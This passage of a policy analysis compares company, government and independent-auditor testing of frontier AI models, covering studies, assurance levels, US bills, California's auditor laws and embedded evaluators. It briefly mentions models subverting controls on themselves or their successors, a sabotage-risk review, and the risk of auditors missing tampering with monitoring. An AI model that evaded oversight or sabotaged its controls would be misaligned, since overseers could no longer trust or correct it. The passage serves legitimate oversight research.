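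The argument is weaker for the dangers that most concern governments. A general-purpose model has countless uses, but officials can name a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, and can write tests for them. Coglianese and Crum accept that a regulator might prescribe specific measures for a well-specified risk while leaving the search for other risks to the firm.

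There is some evidence that the approach works. *Leashes, not guardrails* cites research that found less toxic air pollution in states that required pollution-prevention plans, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning rules took effect. Regulators in those fields can check whether the plans work by measuring emissions or counting illnesses. They could not check a plan to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened in this way, so a poor plan could look successful for years.

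Advocates of company testing attach conditions that a purely voluntary system does not meet. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum say that firms are generally better placed than regulators to understand and monitor the risks, "assuming they have the right incentives". In *Leashes, not guardrails*, they warn that without continuing oversight firms may "go through the motions" and produce plans that exist only on paper, so regulators or third parties must audit the firms. A firm with a bad record might need a regulator to approve its plan. California's SB 53 is close to this model but lacks the compulsory audit. The White House accord has an auditor but no penalties.

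### The case against early public testing

In the spring of 2026 the White House considered requiring developers to get government approval before releasing AI models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said developers should release models after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. According to Encode, an advocacy group, the opposition came from free-market think tanks, policy advisers aligned with the industry and some academics.

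One worry about government testing is that it would lock in bad standards. A commentary in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, says a common set of tests would help the industry but should come from the market. Existing laws give this worry some support. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that nearly every major AI regulation then in force or in draft was based on the assumption that models improve mainly because developers use more data and computing power in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. Developers have since found other ways to improve them, so the amount of computing power is a less reliable sign of danger. A fixed computing threshold can also apply to the wrong companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that today's frontier threshold will soon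 cover ordinary models from smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

Those examples concern which models a law covers, not what a public tester does with them. A legislature may take years to amend a number in a statute, but a government laboratory can replace a test as soon as it finds a better one, provided nobody has written the old one into law. The Institute for Security and Technology also sees a danger in the other direction. If Congress cancels state AI laws before the federal methods and assessors exist, there could be a period with no working rules.

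A second objection is that government testing could let China catch up. Sacks said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Castro (2026) notes in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, and that foreign developers would escape an American approval process. A review that long would wipe out the lead. The 30 days allowed by the current federal order would use up between a ninth and a sixth of it, or less if the government tested while the company ran its own checks. Thorough company testing takes time too, so the extra delay comes from queues and waiting for permission, which depend on how a government organises its testing. China itself already makes companies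 assess many public services before launch.

Opponents also say that approval would favour the largest companies. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb compliance costs more easily than a startup can, and notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for federal licensing in 2023. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says university labs and open-source developers would probably lose out too. This could well be true of a licence that every developer needs. But a duty to maintain a full internal safety team also imposes a fixed cost, and a startup may find it harder to hire biosecurity experts than to send its model to a free government laboratory. A public testing scheme could also set lighter requirements for small firms, as SB 53 does.

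Finally, officials might abuse the power to approve releases. Castro asks how Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone if the government could have held up all the company's releases. The Cato Institute (2026) thinks an FDA for AI would probably punish companies out of political favour. This is a serious objection to letting officials block a release, especially in a country with no agreed definition of a failing result, but a much weaker objection to letting them test. Castro himself wants Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models, and says the major developers have generally not objected to giving the government access.

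### Who judges the results

Most of these arguments are about who can run a good test or who should be able to stop a release. A defender needs other reasons to show that the company should also judge its results. One possible reason is that judging takes context. A score that is acceptable in a model for vetted customers may be unacceptable in one that anybody can download, and the developer knows its own plans. Another is that, without an agreed pass mark, an outsider's verdict is also a matter of opinion, and the company will at least have to live with the consequences. These are reasons to listen to the company, but they don't explain why its opinion should be final. It can describe its plans to an outside judge, and a vague standard makes it easier for an interested party to decide in its own favour.

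Critics object that companies are judging their own work. Tech Policy Press points out that drug companies run clinical trials, but under a framework set by the FDA. Brookings argues that the pursuit of profit will outpace the companies' safeguards, as it says happened with social media.

Defenders reasonably reply that a company can separate its testers from the people building the model. Shevlane and colleagues suggest an internal evaluation team that is independent of the builders and reports directly to the organisation's leaders. The Forum would add outsiders to check the reasoning. A company also has its own reasons to find faults before its customers do. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a food company known for making people ill will not stay in business long.

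A separate reporting line protects a tester from the manager whose model is late, but it gives less protection from the chief executive, who receives the report and also wants the release. The food comparison works best when the customer is the one who gets hurt and knows whom to blame. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may not be the developer's customer and may never learn which model the criminal used. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm's interests and the public's overlap only partly, and add that firms have little motive to reveal what they know about the harm they cause. In addition to internal testing, Shevlane and colleagues wanted outside researchers to have access to the models and independent auditors to help judge whether a model was safe to release.

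## The case for public bodies as the main testers

When a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, economists call the harm to the patients an externality, because it falls on people who had no part in the deal between the developer and its customer. The developer collects the revenue from releasing the model but bears only part of the damage, so it has reason to test less than the patients would want. Stein and colleagues argue that governments need to intervene because this risk falls on people who never consented to it. A public body earns nothing from the release, and its job is to protect the patients as well as the developer's customers.

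This is a strong reason not to let developers judge themselves, but it is just as good a reason to use an independent evaluator that takes no money from them. People who want public testers must also show that a government can do something nobody else can.

### What only a government can do

Governments have secret information that is useful for testing. Their weapons experts know things about pathogens and chemical agents that they can't publish, and their intelligence agencies know which attackers are active. Suppose an agency knows that a terrorist group tried to make a nerve agent and failed at one step. A company tester unaware of the attempt might include two questions about that step in a test of 200, while a government tester would focus the whole test on it.

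Some private staff can get security clearances, but Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas of national security. They also warn against exaggerating the need for clearances. Much of the work on biological tests requires none, because a test can measure how well a model advises on laboratory methods or works out why an experiment failed. Secrecy is a good reason for a government laboratory to write some of the tests, but not all.

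Governments can also use the law to get access. A developer can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes, but a legislature can give testers a right of access to the model and the company's records, as the EU has done for its AI Office. The testers needn't be civil servants, since a law could also require developers to admit evaluators a public body chooses.

Finally, officials answer to voters. If an agency passes a model that later helps someone cause a disaster, legislators can question its director and voters can remove the government, but voters can't remove the head of a company's safety team. This accountability works only if the public can find out what officials decided and why. The current federal arrangement in the United States has a secret threshold and an unpublished framework, so voters have very little information for judging those decisions.

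One argument for public testing is that governments should test a lot now, before the rules mature, because nobody yet knows what a good test looks like, and hand over the routine work to private auditors later. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, health care and parts of cybersecurity, public bodies learned a great deal from continued access to companies' information. They used it to write more standardized guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over work that the public bodies had done. Companies don't always share what they learn from their own access, and Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change as an example.

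Coglianese and Lazer conclude nearly the opposite from the same ignorance. They would leave the methods to firms when regulators can't easily measure the harm. An inspector who reads a firm's records will also learn something, but only about the tests the firm decided to run.

### Running the tests and refusing a release

Suppose a developer reports that its new model broke into two of 50 practice networks and concludes that the model is too weak to need extra protections. A government that runs its own tests would test the model on its own practice networks, with its own tools. A government that only judges the developer's evidence would read the report and ask for the transcripts, and could refuse the release if the evidence didn't persuade it.

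Judging a developer's evidence takes fewer engineers than running the tests, and the developer has to prove its case. If its tests are poor, it can't launch until it produces better ones. But the official reading the report has to work out whether the model failed on 48 networks because it is weak or because the company gave it bad tools. That is hard for someone who has never run such a test, so even a government that only judges evidence needs some staff who do their own testing.

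The power to refuse is separate from the ability to test. UK AISI tests models without that power, and a regulator could hold it even if it had no laboratory. Most of the American proposals would give the government only some of these powers.

### Nine industries compared

Stein and colleagues, a team mostly at the University of Oxford, have made the most systematic attempt to work out which parts of testing a government should take on. They compared how nine industries organise their audits. Eight are American: civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

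They wanted to know why public bodies do so much of the auditing in some industries and so little in others. Their main explanation is what they call criticality, which has four components:

- Risk uncertainty is how hard the dangers are to predict and measure. Their indicators are the length of the relevant international standards and the share still under development.
- Potential for externalities is how badly people outside the company could be hurt, based on the ratings in a national risk register.
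- Verification cost is how hard it is to check a company's claims. Checking a calculation from outside counts as cheap, and experiments in real conditions count as expensive.
- Information sensitivity is how much harm could follow if someone misused what the auditor sees, based on how governments classify such documents.

They also considered how few firms dominate the industry, how rare the auditors' skills are and how much public attention there is. They rated each factor low, medium or high, counted these as 1, 2 and 3, and took the average.

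| Industry | Average rating across all factors |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 |
| Civil aviation | 2.43 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 |
| Financial securities | 1.50 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 |

Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in critical industries with only a few large firms. In aviation, they are heavily involved in designing audits and in collecting and judging the evidence. In nuclear cybersecurity, they judge the evidence, which they collect with the plant's own staff. Private parties do most audits of company accounts and radio devices.

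The study's range for AI is so wide because the researchers could not say how dangerous the technology is. It runs from below the score for the power grid to above the score for nuclear cybersecurity. Readers can therefore use the study to argue either for treating developers like nuclear plants or for private auditors, depending on whether they expect frontier models to cause a catastrophe.

From the nine cases, Stein and colleagues derive a decision procedure with three steps:

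1. Decide how critical the audit is. If criticality is high, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. The company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the testing procedure is standard.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently, or could build them. If there are many audits to do and they involve little sensitive information, private firms have the advantage, because they can expand more easily.
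3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths fit the answers. The options are a public body, an auditor it appoints, an auditor the company selects, and the company's own staff.

Applied to AI, the procedure would directly involve public bodies in tests of critical risks that require grey-box or white-box access and sensitive information. The authors think this could take hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. Private auditors would carry out governance audits, most security audits and some black-box tests, such as standard sets of questions. The government would accredit these auditors and penalise poor work.

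### The procedure applied to two cases

Suppose a tester with permission to fine-tune a new model runs a grey-box test to see whether it can break into a replica of a water company's network. The potential harm to outsiders is high because a real attack could affect the town's drinking water. Uncertainty is also high, because a little more training or a better tool might turn a failed attack into a successful one. Verification is expensive because specialists have to do much of the work by hand and no standard method exists. The results are sensitive because the record of a successful attack would show other people how to repeat it.

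The test is therefore critical, so a public body or its appointees should run it. At the second step, only a few companies make such models, so even an agency that hires slowly might keep up. Stein and colleagues suggest that this kind of test could be carried out by a joint team of government officials, experts those officials appoint, and senior people from the developer. The developer's staff would contribute their knowledge of the model but would not make the final decision.

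To find out whether the same company followed its own safety framework, an auditor reads the minutes of the meeting that approved the last release, checks that staff ran the promised tests, and asks who had the power to object. This is mostly document work, using methods that other industries developed long ago. A leak would embarrass the company but wouldn't help anyone attack a water supply. Private audit firms already employ people who can do this work, so the procedure assigns it to them, under public supervision.

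The second result is less convincing. The company and its models are equally dangerous in both cases, and the governance audit goes to a private firm only because it is cheaper and involves fewer secrets. Suppose the water test finds a serious danger, but the chief executive has quietly taken away the safety committee's power to delay a launch. Only the governance audit would reveal this, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this kind of leniency among auditors that companies select. A public body could avoid it by appointing the auditor itself, even if the auditor came from a private firm.

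A more basic limit, which the authors acknowledge, is that the study describes who audits and doesn't measure which arrangement works. They assume, from earlier research on governance, that a regime works well when the auditor's strengths suit the risks. But they also accept that politics and history shaped these regimes. Aviation, for example, may have public auditors because crashes frightened voters, whether or not public auditors prevent more crashes than private ones would. Some of the study's indicators are also crude. The number of pages in an industry's standards, for instance, may depend more on how its committees work than on how dangerous the industry is.

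### Who writes the tests

Whoever writes a test decides which dangers it can detect. Thurnherr and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Oxford study, adapted that study's procedure to test writing. They describe four arrangements: a public tester writes the test itself, writes it with contractors, pays outsiders to write it independently, or leaves it to the AI company, which may or may not be legally required to write one.

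Their procedure first rules out anyone who lacks the expertise, money, security clearance or model access to write a particular test. They then consider which of the remaining candidates would be fastest and which would be independent enough. If a danger is close and no adequate test exists, they would give the job to whoever can finish it soonest, who might well be the developer.

They also suggest a useful way to handle conflicts of interest, which is to ask whether a public body could tell if a company had written a bad test, and how long that would take. Outside biologists can check a set of biology questions fairly easily, but it is much harder to notice that a company's custom software for drawing out a model's abilities leaves out the most effective technique. A government could therefore accept the questions from the company and still insist on writing the software itself.

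In their worked examples, Thurnherr and colleagues would have public bodies write only some of the tests. They say public bodies should write a white-box test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, since this may require classified information. But to test how much a model helps people who use only unclassified information, they would have governments pay several outside groups to write tests, and perhaps require companies to write some that outsiders can check. They recommend the same approach for black-box tests of hacking.

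One reason to share testing with outside groups is that a government can cut its own laboratory's budget. If the laboratory wrote all the tests, nobody else would be ready to take over. Governments might reasonably subsidise outside groups for the next two to four years and later concentrate on supervising them.

### Mandatory vetting before release

American law has no procedure for stopping a release because of a bad test result, but in June 2026 the government took a model off the market anyway. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, reports that another company found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Anthropic's Fable 5. That company told administration officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. On 12 June the government issued an export-control order that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide.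 It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why, or what had changed to make the model safe.

Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but drew a very different response. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Department of War, so it was hard to tell whether officials were reacting to the danger or to the company.

He wants Congress to replace such improvisation with a mandatory review of every frontier model before its release in the United States. A model that failed would stay off the market. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and reviewers would consult agencies with classified information. A decision to block a model would have a time limit and, as far as possible, be reversible. Reviewers would have to explain their reasoning as openly as they could.

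Sexton would accept either CAISI or licensed private auditors as the reviewer. He argues that roles are clear and access to secrets is easier with CAISI, but concedes that government agencies can be slow and that a president could interfere. Either way, he wants CAISI's budget to rise from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. He criticises two House proposals that rely on private auditors, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, because neither requires anyone to decide before a launch whether the model should go ahead.

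The memo has a good reply to the fear that officials will abuse a power to block releases. The government already has such a power in practice, and a statute could make it use that power predictably. But a new review process wouldn't repeal the old export-control powers. Unless Congress limited those as well, a president could approve a model through the formal process and then suspend it after a phone call.

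### The bills in the Senate

On 29 September 2026, the day the White House signed its voluntary accord with the AI companies, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent for a bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Under that procedure, the Senate passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Republican senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (cited in Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill therefore failed without a vote, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported it.

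Warner had introduced another bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, in July. It shows how much a government can demand without gaining the power to refuse a model's release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to register frontier models and give the NSA each model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a full year at the minimum rate would cost less than 1% of that revenue.

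The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, notes that a bill on these lines would cover models based on what they can do, not how much computing power went into them. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the evaluations and reassess them periodically. But the developer could launch its model when the notice period ended, even if the NSA hadn't finished testing it.

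Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a different public tester a year earlier. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require the secretary of energy to set up an evaluation programme and developers to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying a system. The department would assess risks to civil liberties and workers as well as national security.

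Senate negotiators' September draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, so a state such as California might have lost its own rules in exchange. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

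### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have a veto while independent evaluators do much of the testing. On 10 June, two days before the order against Fable 5, his company asked Congress to require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay dangerous releases. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The current federal testing order covers only cyberattacks.

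Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and place evaluators inside the companies. The government could also block risky training, which would let it act before a company starts using a model internally. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei doesn't want a general pause in AI development.

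David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term usually means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. This could happen, for example, through rules that large companies can afford more easily than startups, which is also AEI's worry about government approval.

Anthropic's June proposal suggests a reply. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup below both financial limits would be exempt even if it trained a very powerful model. That may be a flaw in a safety law, but it makes the proposal a poor tool for keeping startups out of the market. In the framework itself, Anthropic also asks for procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against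 overly broad agency power, and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strict as its own strongest proposals.

Sacks's charge is stronger when applied to the tests themselves. An agency without its own engineers would probably have to borrow its methods from the leading developers, and smaller competitors would then have to pass tests designed around those developers' models. A public laboratory that can write and run its own tests would make this less likely, which gives even opponents of licensing, such as Castro, a reason to support one.

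## The case for independent evaluators under public supervision

Some people want private firms and nonprofits, rather than AI companies or the government, to be the main testers of AI models. These evaluators would also inspect the developers, while a public body would set standards, decide who is qualified, and penalise evaluators who do the work badly. Auditing of listed companies in the United States works roughly this way. A private firm audits the company's accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects the audit firm.

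*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed version of this idea for AI. Several of its nearly 50 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get some of the auditing work, so they are partly arguing for their own profession.

### Why not companies or governments alone

Brundage and colleagues also worry that companies will judge their own models too kindly, and add that people who work closely together may stop voicing doubts. In their view, even an internal audit department separate from the product teams is not independent enough.

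Supporters of independent evaluators also argue that an auditor with several clients can compare them, which an internal team can't do however good its work is. If three developers use similar filters, and all three fail when a user splits a harmful request across several accounts, each company might treat the failure as its own problem. An auditor who works for all three would see the pattern and could pass on the remedy without revealing anyone's secrets.

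Supporters of independent evaluators object to government testing partly because models change quickly and most governments struggle to hire and keep people with the rare skills needed to test them. They also worry that government auditing would concentrate power. Governments will write the rules for AI, enforce them and use the technology for national security, so if they also did the auditing, one institution would control nearly all the oversight. Private auditors would spread that control, although a government that licenses auditors could still pressure them by threatening their licences.

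Private auditors wouldn't be enough on their own either. Without a public body to set minimum standards and punish negligence, Brundage and colleagues expect audits to turn into "compliance theater".

### Four levels of assurance

An accurate audit of one model can miss risks in how the company uses and protects its models. The public chatbot may be safe while the company's engineers use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. The company may give the model a new tool the week after the audit. Even if the public service is secure, a thief who stole a poorly protected copy of the model's weights could run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

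A thorough audit of that kind is expensive, so they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take more skill to bring out; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
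| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; deliberate concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has done no secret training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
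| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full access, including to hardware, with surprise inspections | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The developer in the earlier example reports that its new model broke into only two of 50 practice networks. At AAL-1, the auditor would run some hacking tests of their own but mostly take the company's word for everything else. At AAL-2, they would repeat a sample of the company's tests, read the record of the release decision, and check that customers are getting the same model. At AAL-3, they would also track the company's computing power to see whether it was training a stronger model that it hadn't mentioned.

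An AAL-4 audit would assume that the company might be lying. Several teams would work separately, check the chips for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues base this level on arms control and think it might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first AAL-1 audits. They set the date for AAL-2 on the assumption that the industry would invest in ways to protect trade secrets and agree on methods. Some of the embedded work that began in autumn 2026 has features of AAL-2. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are long enough for that level, but Transluce's six weeks probably are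 not. AAL-3 is much further off, partly because someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor.

A high assurance level means that the auditor is confident in its conclusions, which could be that a company's safeguards are terrible. A good result also means little if the standard is weak. If a company promises very little in its framework, even an AAL-4 auditor might find that it had kept every promise. Brundage and colleagues concede that existing regulations contain few substantive standards to audit against.

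### An auditor of auditors

If audit standards are too rigid, auditors may follow a checklist and miss the real dangers, but if they are too loose, companies can choose a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to address both problems. It would write standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, for instance by having another auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. The government would approve the standards, but the nonprofit could pay its staff more than the civil service does.

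Such a body could fall under the influence of the industry it supervises, or of a government. The authors would therefore reserve many board seats for people from outside both AI and auditing, and let several governments appoint and remove members. Until the body exists, they want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public reviews of audit quality. Those reviews could embarrass careless auditors but couldn't bar them from working.

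They also propose rules for auditors. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and people who move between auditors and developers should wait before working on their former employer's audit. No auditor should depend too heavily on one client. Other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but that would be hard to apply to AI because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator with five equal clients and no other income would get 20% of its fees from each. The authors suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work.

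### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that create parts of such a system. One of them, SB 813, passed its final votes 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) with expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, included a special standards and safety commission, but the final law does not create one.

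An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. When designating IVOs, the agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest, is independent of the company in its operations and management, and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. The agency can suspend or drop an IVO for reasons that include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

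The law explicitly allows companies to develop or deploy a model without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. An audit that meets the identified standards gives a company some legal benefit, because it is relevant evidence if someone later sues over harm, though it doesn't settle the case.

The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for designation. IVOs must report each year on their methods and funding, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. If the agency uses all its time, the first reports won't appear before 2029.

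The other law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The definition probably covers checking whether a developer followed its published safety framework, as SB 53 requires, but it might not cover testing how well a model can hack.

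AB 1405's independence rules are more specific than SB 813's. Registered auditors may not check their own work or audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the matter under audit. No one may negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it. The original bill also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version dropped this, so an auditor could join the company the day after finishing. The agency can add stricter rules.

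The auditor's report must describe any gaps in the evidence or access, which would help a reader judge how much to rely on the audit. But the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the audited company, and it doesn't require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own profession's standards.

California will therefore supervise auditors without requiring any frontier developer to hire one. This may still be useful preparation, because a later law could require audits and rely on auditors the state had already checked.

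### What the developers have agreed to

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed immediately, and Sam Altman followed with a promise for OpenAI. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for the arrangement.

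In October, Anthropic began hosting six METR employees, who work in its offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also has a programme with Accenture, is working with SecureBio, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

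OpenAI's pilot is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked for less. OpenAI's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. It wants to know whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's access has limits, but OpenAI agreed that Apollo can explain them publicly. If OpenAI withholds access to a system, Apollo can therefore tell readers that its conclusions don't cover that system.

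Earlier in the year, METR had negotiated different terms for its study of four developers' internal models. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR says this gave it more editorial independence than outside evaluators had in previous work. Readers may still have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

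Funding is another source of dependence. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and payments from developers fund most of these organisations. METR says on its website that companies it has worked with also provided model access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of a model. METR uses them for research as well as evaluations.

### Control over what an evaluator needs

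An evaluator may write its own tests and still need someone else's permission to run them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish design authority, which is control over what evaluators test and how they score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the tests depend on. They also ask on what terms evaluators get these resources, whether the resources are good enough, and whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish their findings and continue their work without anyone's approval.

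The study's researchers applied the framework to documents from 12 African evaluation projects and from three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the main testing and analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Lack of money can't fully explain this, since the study found a similar division of work among the network's mostly high-income members. The EU AI Office, for example, ran tests that others had designed.

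None of the evaluators that had design authority but lacked infrastructure authority achieved more than partial independence. This partly follows from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can run tests, repeat them and sustain the work. The sample is also small and limited to well-documented projects. But the distinction between design and infrastructure authority helps in judging the new embedded teams. METR reaches its own conclusions at Anthropic, while Anthropic controls the models, the equipment and the building. Anthropic would keep most of that control even if someone else paid METR.

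### Choice, payment and access

Critics say that an evaluator can hardly be independent when the developer chooses it and may pay it. Banning payment for favourable results doesn't remove the problem, because the evaluator may still want another contract or access to the next model. Defenders can reply that evaluators depend on their reputations and do publish unwelcome findings, as METR did when it thought Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold. Such findings are some evidence of independence, but outsiders can't see which criticisms evaluators chose to omit.

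Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose their financial ties and the terms of their contracts. Disclosure helps readers spot a compromised evaluator, but it doesn't make the evaluator less dependent on its existing clients.

Gyges thinks the lack of authority is just as serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank that shut out its supervisors would face legal trouble, while a developer that dismissed METR would face only bad publicity.

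That publicity could hurt a company when customers and officials are watching. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do when they withhold a clean opinion. This works if somebody acts on the auditor's report. For example, an insurer might refuse cover, or a government department might buy from another company. For a developer that needs neither insurance nor government contracts, only a legal right of access like the EU AI Office's would be enough.

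### A small and close-knit profession

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluated frontier AI full time from outside the companies, including staff in government institutes. They estimated that Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 employees. If it is still that size, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are at least 30% of its staff.

The authors think there are enough people to cover most developers at the lower assurance levels but not at the highest. They would train academics and have specialist groups subcontract for large professional firms. They also want limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, because a small nonprofit might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous models for fear of a lawsuit it couldn't afford. But more staff won't help if the work is poor. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief,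 said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

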